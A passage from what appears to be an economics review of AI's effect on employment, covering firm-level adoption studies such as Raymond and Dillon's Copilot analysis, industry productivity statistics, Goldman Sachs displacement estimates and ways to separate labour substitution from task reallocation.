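| −0.6% | 31.9 million | None |
| 0% | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
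| +0.7% | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| +1.5% | 34.3 million | 2.4 million |

A fall of 0.6% a year is plausible if companies were still correcting for the pandemic hiring boom. But growth of 1.5% isn't absurd either. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes steady growth in the main white-collar industries during the 2010s, so a trend measured from after the financial crisis would probably be steeper than one measured from 2005, which would make more jobs appear to be missing.

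The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. White-collar work has therefore clearly done worse than other work, whatever the reason. The report also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs made up a 3–8% smaller share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 than on average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But the average since 2021 includes the hiring boom, which may have raised it more in these industries than elsewhere.

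The organisations involved also have an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. That interest doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the researchers didn't attribute the whole shortfall to AI.

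Executives' estimates suggest that AI accounts for a minority of the missing jobs. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues saw almost no effect in 2025. Even if AI eliminates the 502,000 jobs they expected for 2026, and all of them are white-collar, it would explain only about a third of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The true share could be higher if executives overlooked vacancies their managers left unfilled, or if they cut hiring in anticipation of AI and attributed the cuts to something else.

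## Comparisons of firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Data on occupations can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring young people were the ones using AI, so economists compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. But growing companies tend to adopt new software early, because they have money to spend and more work than their staff can handle. They would have hired more people even without AI, so in a simple comparison their growth looks like an effect of AI. Economists call this problem selection into adoption.

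Selection can also make AI appear to reduce hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In the year to September 2022, before Copilot was on sale to large companies, those that would buy it by mid-2025 grew by 10.5% and the rest by 5.4%. A simple comparison of the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release suggests that AI cut the buyers' hiring of technical staff by about 10% but raised their number of technical staff by about 7%. Both results come from the hiring boom of 2021, when the buyers recruited unusually fast. Their hiring therefore had further to fall, but most of the people they had recruited still worked there.

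### A review date set before Copilot existed

To get around selection, researchers need something that makes some firms adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their growth. Raymond and Dillon used the dates when GitHub reviews its contracts with large companies. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores companies' code and helps their programmers work on it together. The reviews happen about once a year and are the easiest time to add a product, because the customer's legal, security and purchasing staff are already involved. When GitHub launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023, every customer already had a date for its next review, and nobody had chosen that date with Copilot in mind.

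The study covers 5,414 companies based in the Americas and Europe that together employ 38% of American programmers. The average company has 8,284 employees, of whom 823 do technical work. The employment data come from Revelio Labs, which reconstructs people's careers from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. Raymond and Dillon used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at companies that had reached their review with changes at companies still waiting for theirs.

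They then worked out the effect of adopting Copilot from the effect of reaching a review:

1. Before Copilot, the average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. Four quarters after a review, hiring was about 7% lower than at companies still waiting, which is equivalent to about 51 hires.
2. The 51 is an average for all reviewed companies, and the review made no difference to most of them. Some would have bought Copilot by then anyway, and others still hadn't. The review raised the share of companies with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points.
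3. If reviews affect hiring only by leading companies to adopt Copilot, this 21.5% of companies must account for the entire fall. Their own hiring must have fallen by between four and five times the average.
4. Raymond and Dillon do the division in logarithms, which handle large percentage changes better. The average fall is 0.073 in logarithms, and 0.073/0.215 is 0.34. That corresponds to a fall of 29%, from 55 hires a quarter to 39.

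The 29% figure applies only to companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Companies that rushed to buy it or never wanted it may respond differently.

Scaling up the estimate also widens its 95% interval, which runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the 29% fall is not statistically significant. The monthly data for all reviewed companies give slightly stronger evidence that hiring fell. Twelve months after a review, their technical hiring was 7.6% lower, with an interval from a 14% fall to a fall of less than 1%.

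The third step would fail if reviews coincided with something else that reduces hiring, such as the annual budget. To check this, Raymond and Dillon repeated the analysis as if each review had taken place a year earlier, before companies could buy Copilot, and found no significant effect. This test is weak because it follows hiring for only two quarters, and most of the fall after the real reviews came later than that. Two quarters after the made-up review dates, hiring was about 3% lower, compared with 5% after the real ones, and chance could explain either figure.

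Accountant hiring is a better test because a tight budget should reduce it along with programmer hiring, but it did not fall after reviews. The result also barely changes when Raymond and Dillon allow companies of different sizes and industries to follow different trends. This check matters because GitHub's sales staff had signed their largest customers early in the year, so larger companies tended to have earlier reviews.

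### Fewer junior coders

The clearest result is about which jobs companies stopped filling. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate, from job descriptions that predate Copilot, what share of each job consisted of tasks Copilot helps with, such as writing and debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers and 33% for data engineers, but only 7% for systems engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly design hardware and other products.

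Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding, and neither trait predicted the fall by itself. At companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no detectable change. Both estimates are imprecise, and the uncertainty interval for the 40% fall just includes zero. But junior hiring fell much further relative to experienced hiring in code-heavy roles than in other technical roles. That difference is far too large to be chance, and budget cuts would not easily explain it.

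Companies also became choosier when hiring experienced software engineers. New recruits were 1.3 years further on from their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Among junior technical recruits, the share entering code-heavy roles fell from 72% to an estimated 52%. Companies advertised about 14% fewer technical vacancies but filled them no more slowly, which suggests that they wanted fewer people rather than having trouble finding them.

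Microsoft has a stake in these results. It sells Copilot, employs Dillon, gave Raymond a research fellowship and supplied the adoption data through GitHub. It isn't obvious which result Microsoft would prefer, because it may want customers to expect savings from Copilot but not want the public to blame it for shutting out graduates.

### Why headcount hardly moves at first

Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in technical headcount or in the number of technical workers leaving. Hiring 39 people a quarter instead of 55 leaves the average company 16 people short, which is less than 0.2% of its 8,284 employees in all jobs but about 2% of its 823 technical staff. If hiring stayed at the lower rate, the shortfall would grow to a substantial share of the technical staff within a few years.

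The headcount result also doesn't rule out a sizable fall. A year after a review, technical headcount was an estimated 1.6% lower on average across all reviewed companies, with an interval from a 5% fall to a 2% rise. Scaled up in the same way as the hiring figures, that would mean a fall of about 8% at companies that adopted AI because of the review, with a very wide margin of error that includes no change.

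To see the effect of a lasting hiring cut, suppose a company starts with 823 technical workers and would hire 55 more each quarter without Copilot and 39 with it. Suppose also that 5.6% of its technical workers leave each quarter either way, which was the rate for all staff at these companies before the launch.

| Time since adoption | Technical staff without Copilot | Technical staff with Copilot | Difference |
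|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 854 | 795 | −7% |
| 3 years | 898 | 756 | −16% |
| 5 years | 926 | 732 | −21% |
| Eventually | 973 | 690 | −29% |

Headcount eventually falls by the same percentage as hiring, because the size of a workforce depends on how many people join and how long they stay. After five years, the company has dismissed no one but has 91 fewer technical workers than it started with. It has 194 fewer than it would otherwise have had, a gap equal to about 2% of its whole workforce.

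These figures are only an illustration. If the true fall in hiring is 10%, headcount eventually falls by 10% too. Headcount may shrink more slowly if staff stay longer because other employers are also hiring less. Hiring could also recover if companies cut it because they expected more from AI than it delivered, or if they find more software worth building now that it costs less. But the fall could also be larger, because the study ends in June 2025 and most of its data come from when Copilot suggested code and answered questions. Today's agents can do far more of a junior programmer's job.

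Most of these companies would have hired fewer people even without Copilot. Average technical hiring among adopters and non-adopters combined fell from 55 a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot caused 10% of this decline if they count only the effect of the reviews, and 51% if every adopter responded as strongly as those that adopted because of a review. About half the decline or more therefore seems to have other causes. It began in March 2022, as interest rates started to rise and ten months before companies could buy Copilot.

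### Heavy spenders that grew

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that the firms that spent the most on AI grew. It used payment records for 21,559 American firms from Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. It classed the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those months as heavy adopters and the rest as light adopters.

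Over the first two years, headcount at heavy adopters was on average 10.2% higher than at comparable firms (interval about 5% to 15%). Entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Light adopters showed no significant change in either.

Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with firms that adopted later and spent similar amounts, to reduce selection bias. This is much better than comparing them with firms that never adopted, which were growing more slowly beforehand. But it doesn't account for why a firm adopted when it did. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same few months. Of the adopters, 34% had venture capital, compared with fewer than 10% of non-adopters. Headcount also differed significantly between heavy adopters and the comparison firms in three of the 11 months checked before adoption.

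The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Firms that began by spending about $34 per employee a month had an estimated gain of about 21% after one year and 32% after 18 months. AI may have helped some of them expand, but it seems more likely that much of the spending came from firms that were about to grow anyway. The gain was statistically significant only in the information industry, which includes software companies.

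Heavy adopters are also very small, with 27 employees on average before adoption. The 1,664 in the sample employed about 44,000 people, while the 3,969 light adopters employed about 770,000. If the 10.2% rise applied to all the heavy adopters' staff, they would have added about 4,500 jobs. The estimated 0.6% fall among light adopters would cancel that out. The interval around that estimate runs from a fall of nearly 4% to a rise of more than 2%, or from about 28,000 jobs lost to 20,000 gained. The light adopters, who employ almost all the workers at these firms, could therefore have lost far more jobs than the heavy adopters gained, although the paper says that its results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss".

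Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp and Simon works for Revelio Labs, the two companies that supplied all the data. Neither company mainly sells AI models, though both benefit from attention to their data.

### Studies of larger groups of firms

AI adoption seems to have raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment in the short run. This estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which combined survey answers on AI use with company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States.

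One study of European firms dealt with selection by using the adoption rate among similar American firms instead of each European firm's own decision to adopt. That rate should reflect how useful AI is to that kind of business rather than how well the European firm is doing. The method assumes that the kinds of business suited to AI weren't growing faster or slower than others for unrelated reasons. This assumption clearly fails for technology companies in 2021 and 2022.

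If productivity rises by 4% and employment doesn't change, output must also rise by about 4%, so e·p·s in the basic condition is close to 1 for these firms. Demand across their industries may be less elastic than that suggests, because adopters may have taken the extra sales from competitors. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) summary of *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the productivity gain to capital deepening (more equipment and software per worker) and reports that wages rose at adopting firms. The BIS, which serves central banks, and the European Investment Bank both published the study, and neither sells AI.

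*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) found that employment grew more slowly at listed companies that had adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini, of the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, used an AI model to find companies whose managers described using AI in two consecutive quarterly calls with investors, and matched 1,296 of them with similar companies that had not adopted it. After ChatGPT's release, employment at adopters grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than at the matched companies, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.3 points. Over three years, that difference would add up to about 2% of headcount.

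Rice and Guerrini argue that adopters began to substitute AI for labour only after ChatGPT. The evidence for a change is thin, because the estimate for earlier years was also negative, at 0.3 points a year, and chance could explain the difference between that and the later estimate. Managers who already plan to cut costs also have reasons to mention AI to investors. Matching companies on past growth, size and profits can't account for plans that outsiders don't know about.

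### Junior staff at adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at seniority, using Revelio's data on about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 3.7% of firms had done so, and they accounted for 16% of jobs in the sample.

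Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at non-adopters. The fall was mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers. The junior staff they already had became less likely to leave. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than at other firms, as it had for years.

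Hosseini and Lichtinger, of Harvard University, took several steps to deal with selection. They compared junior with senior staff in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affects both groups equally, and again found a 9% fall. They also allowed for different trends in each industry and found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates. They separately followed firms from the date of their first integrator advertisement. Relative to other firms, junior employment was stable before that date and 8% lower two years after it.

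In their main comparison, however, junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when almost none of these firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do junior work soon. Some firms may also have used AI before they advertised. Alternatively, something other than AI may have reduced junior employment at large technology-heavy firms in early 2023, when many of them were reversing their pandemic hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such fall at Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, but that is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work.

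| Study | Sign of adoption | Comparison firms | Employment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licences | Firms still waiting for a contract review | Technical hiring down 29%, no detectable change in headcount |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI companies | Firms that adopted later | Headcount up 10% at heavy adopters, no detectable change at light ones |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Survey answers | Firms whose American peers use AI less | No adverse effect |
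| Rice and Guerrini | Managers' statements to investors | Similar firms that never adopted | Growth 0.7 points a year slower |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisements for AI integrators | Firms that never advertised for one | Junior employment down 9% |

The studies disagree partly because they sample different kinds of firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters have about 550 employees on average and Raymond and Dillon's have about 10,800, while the heavy spenders on Ramp have 27. Large employers could be hiring fewer juniors while AI-intensive start-ups hire more. Raymond and Dillon's study deals with selection best of the five, because companies couldn't choose their review dates in response to Copilot, but its estimates are the least precise.

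Three of the five studies also depend on Revelio's data, including both that found reduced junior hiring, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Raymond and Dillon compared Revelio's figures with those in companies' official filings. The correlation was 0.76 for total headcount but only 0.58 for year-to-year changes, which these studies need to measure.

### Why juniors can lose when novices gain most

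In the customer-support and writing trials, the least skilled workers gained most from AI. This doesn't imply that employers should want more of them, because everyone in those trials did the same tasks, whereas juniors and seniors in a firm do different ones.

Suppose a company has ten juniors who each do ten routine tasks a week and ten seniors who each do ten difficult ones. AI makes the juniors 40% faster and the seniors 10% faster. If the company still wants 100 tasks of each kind a week, it needs about seven juniors and nine seniors, so more juniors lose their jobs because their speed increased more.

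Hosseini and Lichtinger's model adds two further effects. AI may take over some tasks entirely, mostly routine ones that juniors do. But it may also help juniors enough that firms give them some of the seniors' tasks, which would increase demand for juniors. The researchers looked for both effects in job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs but not in those for senior jobs, though the evidence for the junior change is statistically weak. The researchers found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs.

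Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding is also easier to separate from the rest of a job. A manager can describe a small piece of code, assign it and check the result, whether a junior programmer or an AI writes it. Besides writing code, experienced engineers decide how a system should work and are responsible when it fails. With Copilot, they may do routine coding that they would previously have given to a junior colleague.

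*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence against the view that juniors have suffered more. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen about equally since spring 2022. Their result covers all employers, so it could miss a shift at a minority of them. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, the 9% fall at adopters removes little more than 1% of junior jobs across their whole sample. A loss of that size is far too small to explain the 19% gap for young workers in ADP's payroll data, unless many other employers use AI without advertising for integrators.

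### From one firm to the whole market

Even a perfect comparison of firms doesn't show what happens to total employment, because adopters can grow at their rivals' expense. Suppose an adopter and its rival each employ 100 people. The adopter takes customers from the rival and grows to 104 employees, while the rival shrinks to 94. The adopter is now almost 11% larger than its rival, about the gain that Kharazian and colleagues report for heavy spenders, but total employment has fallen from 200 to 198.

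Comparisons can instead overstate job losses when firms compete for recruits. If an adopter turns away a graduate who then joins its rival, the comparison shows a loss even though the graduate has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet tracked how many graduates found such jobs. Those who did may still lose out if they would have learned more from the experts at a larger firm.

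These comparisons also miss anything that affects adopters and non-adopters equally, such as a general freeze on junior hiring because employers expect better AI. Some also leave out new firms. The companies in Raymond and Dillon's study are 47 years old on average, and all were GitHub customers before Copilot went on sale to large companies. In Esposito and Zhang's data on the spread of computers, new firms added jobs while older ones shrank. If cheaper software leads people to start companies today, a study of established employers will count the jobs that AI removes but miss those it creates at new firms.

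## Productivity and employment statistics for industries and countries

National statistics cover new companies, shrinking rivals and people who move to another industry, which a comparison of established firms can miss. But they also reflect everything else that affects an economy. Economists most often cite output per job as a sign of AI's effect, and it rises when output grows or headcount falls.

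### Output up, payrolls down

The American information sector includes software publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, its output rose 35% after inflation and its payroll employment fell 10%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Output per job therefore rose 50% (1.35/0.90 = 1.5).

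Ordinary percentages don't divide this rise neatly between its two parts. Output growth alone would have raised output per job by 35%, and the smaller payroll alone would have raised it by 11%, which makes 46% rather than 50%. Logarithms do add up:

ln(1.50) = ln(1.35) − ln(0.90)

0.405 = 0.300 + 0.105

The smaller payroll accounts for 0.105/0.405, or about a quarter of the rise.

This arithmetic doesn't show why employment fell. AI may have let companies produce more with fewer people, or companies may have cut staff they hired in the pandemic boom and never fully needed. The mix of businesses may also have changed. Suppose a sector has 90 broadcasting jobs that each produce $100,000 a year and 10 data-centre jobs that each produce $400,000. If broadcasting shrinks to 70 jobs and data centres grow to 20, the sector's employment falls by 10% and its output per job rises by 28%, even though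 output per job hasn't changed in either business.

A quarter is not an estimate of AI's share either. AI could also have caused some of the output growth, partly because companies in this sector sell AI. When a hospital pays for more computing power to run AI, a data centre's output grows whether or not its own staff use AI.

Output per job in this sector was also rising fast long before ChatGPT. In mid-2026 it was about 19% above its 2005–22 trend, so more than half of the 50% rise would have happened if the trend had continued. On the full-conversion reading, the sector would have produced just as much without the extra 19%, so it now has 16% fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had (1/1.19 = 0.84). At the other extreme, employment would have shrunk anyway and the sector would have produced less.

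The information sector has only 1.8% of American employment, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), so even a 16% loss of the sector's jobs would equal about 0.3% of the national total.

### The industries that use AI most

Eric Basmajian, who runs the research firm EPB Research, grouped the information industry with professional services and finance. Economists usually count these three industries as the heaviest users of AI. Together they have about 15% of jobs and produce about a quarter of private output. The table compares Basmajian's results, as reported by Human Resources Director, with the St. Louis Fed's.

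| Growth in output per worker | Longer-run rate per year | Recent rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Information, professional services and finance | 2.2% (2005–22) | About 5% (since end of 2022) |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% (2005–22) | 1.4% (since end of 2022) |
| Information only | 7.7% (2010–26) | 13.7% (year to mid-2026) |
| Whole economy | 1.2% (2010–26) | 2.2% (year to mid-2026) |

Three and a half years of growth at 5% a year instead of 2.2% leaves output per worker about 10% higher. If these industries would have produced the same amount without that gain, they would have needed 10% more staff, equal to about 1.5% of American jobs.

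AI probably doesn't account for the whole 10%. Typical American users report that AI saves them about 5.5% of their working time. If everyone in these industries were a typical user and turned all the saved time into output, productivity would rise by about 6%. The survey could miss some large savings, and it leaves out AI that works without an employee, such as a chatbot that answers customers. But many people in these industries don't use AI, so other causes probably matter a lot.

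The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the gains within professional services were concentrated in computer systems design and a miscellaneous group of business services, so they aren't good evidence about law firms or accountants.

In a client note of 26 October, Goldman Sachs economists found that, among American industries outside manufacturing, those that use AI more in daily operations had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both links were statistically significant. Four days earlier, another Goldman note had described the link with employment growth as slightly negative but not significant, according to 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. A result that becomes significant so easily is weak evidence, and a correlation between industries can't show that AI was the cause.

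The estimated loss was also small. Goldman put employment growth in the most exposed industries about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and hiring to build data centres and other AI-related projects roughly offset this shortfall. The finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate 502,000 jobs in 2026, or about 125,000 every three months. Either they overestimated the loss, or much of it is in places where comparing an industry with its own trend doesn't reveal it.

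### Mostly American and mostly technology

John Burn-Murdoch, chief data reporter of the *Financial Times*, examined the same pattern and was sceptical that AI explains it. The rise in productivity barely appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. In the United States it comes largely from technology companies with flat or shrinking payrolls, and it began in 2022, as interest rates rose and well before today's AI agents. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) also cites the *Financial Times*'s caution that higher productivity in these figures may reflect lower headcount more than higher output. But in the information sector, at least, output growth accounts for most of the rise.

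The international comparison is good evidence against a large effect, since offices in London and Toronto can buy the same AI tools as offices in New York, but it can't rule out a modest one. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that AI raised productivity by 4% at European firms that adopted it. If those firms produced half of a country's output, national productivity would rise by about 2%. An energy shock or a weak export market could easily hide a gain of that size if it were spread over several years.

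The information sector's figures support the objection about timing. Output per job rose 50% between late 2022 and mid-2026. It grew 13.7% in the final year, which implies growth of about 12% a year until mid-2025. Output per job therefore grew nearly as fast when most workers had only chatbots and code suggestions as it did once agents could work alone for hours.

Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics drew the opposite conclusion in a note that Fortune (2026) reported in February. He accepted that technology companies first cut staff because they had hired too many in the pandemic. Because the cuts continued while the industry boomed, however, he concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity. Over-hiring becomes a less convincing explanation each year, but companies that are spending heavily on data centres may also be cutting staff to pay for them.

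The data-centre boom also complicates the national figures. Measured American labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7% for 2025 in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026). He stressed that statisticians had revised payroll growth down by 403,000 jobs while output held up. That revision is about 0.25% of all payroll jobs, so it accounts for little of the faster growth.

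Workers can produce more per hour because they have more equipment, or because their employer uses the equipment more intensively. Economists try to remove both effects by calculating growth in utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity, which is the output growth that changes in labour, capital and the intensity of their use don't explain. This growth was just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). One year's figure is weak evidence because it depends on several uncertain estimates, but it fits the view that investment accounts for much of the recent growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard University that spending on data centres and related investment produced roughly 90% of American economic growth in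 the first half of 2025. Such spending can raise national output per job before the data centres save any labour.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that AI has had small effects on total productivity so far. They attribute most of the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

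### Few new jobs and low unemployment

American employers cut 6,000 payroll jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The loss is too small to distinguish from a modest gain. In the same jobs report, the government removed 78,000 jobs from its estimates for September and October, according to AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). A month earlier, it had added 84,000 jobs to its estimates for August and September, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

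The job losses by industry are not clear evidence that AI is replacing workers. Transport and warehousing lost about 13,000 jobs, more than any loss in office work that Carbonaro lists, and generative AI does little of the work there. Finance lost 5,000. AI is a more plausible cause in insurance, which is largely office work and where employment had fallen for 13 months in a row.

Few people are losing their jobs. In September, employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of payroll employment, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%. In early November, the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025.

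Weak job growth and low unemployment can occur together because the unemployment rate depends on the size of the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. With 6.9 million people unemployed at a rate of 4.0%, the American labour force is about 172 million. If it grows by 1% a year, the economy must add about 138,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment at 4.0%. If it grows by 0.2%, about 28,000 a month are enough, and if it doesn't grow, none are needed.

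The labour force has been growing very slowly because the population is ageing and immigration has fallen. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that job creation and labour-force growth were both close to zero in 2025. Job growth and unemployment are also only loosely connected in forecasts for 2027. The Congressional Budget Office expects 31,000 new jobs a month and 4.5% unemployment, while J.P. Morgan expects at least 137,000 new jobs a month and 4.1% unemployment.

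So neither figure is a good test of whether AI is shrinking employment. A shortage of workers could slow job growth even if AI had no effect. And if AI removed some jobs while the labour force stopped growing, unemployment might not rise.

If employers wanted many more workers than they could find, they should be raising wages to compete for staff, so pay is a partial test of demand for labour. But average hourly earnings grew by only 3.0% in the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was near 4%. Demand for labour therefore seems weak too. AI could be one reason, and high interest rates another. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise its key rate on 9 December, for the second time since September.

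### Waiting for a recession

Higher interest rates increase the risk of a downturn, and Goldman Sachs economists think most of the job displacement from AI will happen during downturns. Their main historical evidence is that routine workers, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics, became a permanently smaller share of the American workforce in four past recessions, while their share held steady when the economy was growing.

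This might happen in the department of 100, for example. Suppose AI saves 5% of everyone's time, but business is good and the manager keeps all 100 people. Then a recession reduces the work by 10%. The department needs about 86 people (0.95 × 0.90 × 100), so the manager dismisses 14. When the work returns to its old level, the department needs 95 people and the manager hires nine. The five lost jobs appear in the statistics as recession losses, although AI had made them unnecessary before the recession began.

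Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. The estimate comes from past technologies, in three steps:

1. Each 1% that technology added to productivity increased the share of workers who left or lost their jobs by a cumulative 0.5–0.6 percentage points. It also lowered hiring by about 0.2 points.
2. Goldman expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies.
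3. Multiplying gives 15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers displaced, and slower hiring reduces employment by another 15 × 0.2 = 3%.

The 9% is the share of workers who would have to leave their current job. Many of them would find another, so it isn't a forecast that the economy will have 9% fewer jobs. In June, Briggs said these workers would be "reallocated to new positions". Goldman's previous estimate, from August 2025, was 6–7%, within a range of 3–14%. Both estimates assume a 15% productivity gain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

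The harm depends on how quickly this happens. Goldman Sachs puts the 9% at about 15 million people over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, which would raise current layoffs by about 8% even if employers dismissed all of them. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a single year of recession, layoffs would rise by almost 40%. Fortune (2026) reports that, in Goldman's data, workers displaced by technology already fare worse than other displaced workers, and that a recession widens the gap by about three weeks in time spent unemployed and by five percentage points in the risk of leaving the labour force.

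Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, including photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, typists and travel agents. On average, they lost 25% of their jobs within five years, and photo processors lost nearly 60%. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose over those years, employment in these occupations fell by an additional 4%. In a recession that raised unemployment by three points, an average loss of 25% would thus become about 37%. These occupations are among those that technology hit hardest, so their losses show roughly how badly an exposed occupation can do but are a poor guide to the typical one.

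In these occupations, jobs disappeared mainly because more people left. The yearly rate at which people quit or were dismissed rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Goldman therefore recommends watching layoff announcements for early signs of displacement. By contrast, the payroll evidence on AI so far shows hiring falling and young workers in exposed jobs becoming less likely to leave. AI may be affecting employment differently from older technologies, or the layoffs may not have started yet.

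Four recessions are a small sample, and each had its own causes. Recessions usually hit factories and construction hard, so routine jobs would have lost share at those times even without new technology. Those jobs never recovered, which is better evidence of automation, though imports could also have kept factory jobs from returning.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" that changes the economy only as fast as organisations can change how they work, however quickly the models improve. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat, the core tasks, shrinks while the bun, checking and supervision, grows. He also says AI will change mental work as cranes changed physical work, where people still build skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel.

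Adoption is still low enough to make this plausible. According to 赵, only 23% of American organisations have made AI part of any regular work process. Computers took decades to raise measured productivity. Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far (Fortune, 2026), and added that the long term could be far off. Richard Hanania, a political writer, thinks office politics will slow the process further, because managers like having people to boss around, want somebody to share the blame, and don't enjoy cutting jobs.

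The analogy with computers is less reassuring than it sounds, because computers are a normal technology in this sense and they helped to eliminate many of the clerical jobs in Goldman's sample. A technology that spreads slowly can still shrink an occupation by a quarter given enough time, and the crane reduced the number of people a builder needs to lift steel. Hanania's reasons for keeping staff are also weakest in a recession, when a manager short of money can no longer afford to keep them.

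The two views make similar predictions for 2027. Goldman expects the economy to grow by 2.4% and forecasts another year of little hiring and few dismissals, with AI affecting jobs more after that. If AI spreads slowly, 2027 should look much the same, and so should the following years, with jobs changing more than they disappear.

A recession would better distinguish between these two possibilities. If Goldman is right, employers will make unusually deep cuts to jobs exposed to AI and won't restore them when sales recover. If few organisations have learned to work with fewer people by then, they will have to rehire for most of those jobs. Employers cut staff in every recession, so economists will have to wait until output has recovered to see how many of the jobs come back.

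## Separating substitution from task reallocation

Economists wouldn't have to wait for a recession if they could see what firms do with the hours AI saves. But most of their data are headcounts, and a firm that uses AI can keep the same headcount for very different reasons.

### Four explanations for flat headcount

Suppose the department of 100 settles insurance claims. Before AI, it settled 1,000 claims a week, and each took four hours of work. A year after adopting AI, it still has 100 people. There are at least four possible explanations:

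1. AI saves no time overall, because staff draft letters faster but spend just as long correcting them.
2. Each claim takes 5% less time, and staff spend the difference on other tasks, such as investigating fraud.
3. Each claim takes 5% less time, but lower prices have attracted enough new customers to keep everyone busy.
4. The department now needs only 95 people, but nobody has left yet and the manager doesn't want to dismiss anyone.

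| Explanation | Hours per claim | Claims per week | Hours on other tasks | Spare hours | If five people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real saving | 4.0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Manager replaces them |
| Task reallocation | 3.8 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | Manager replaces them |
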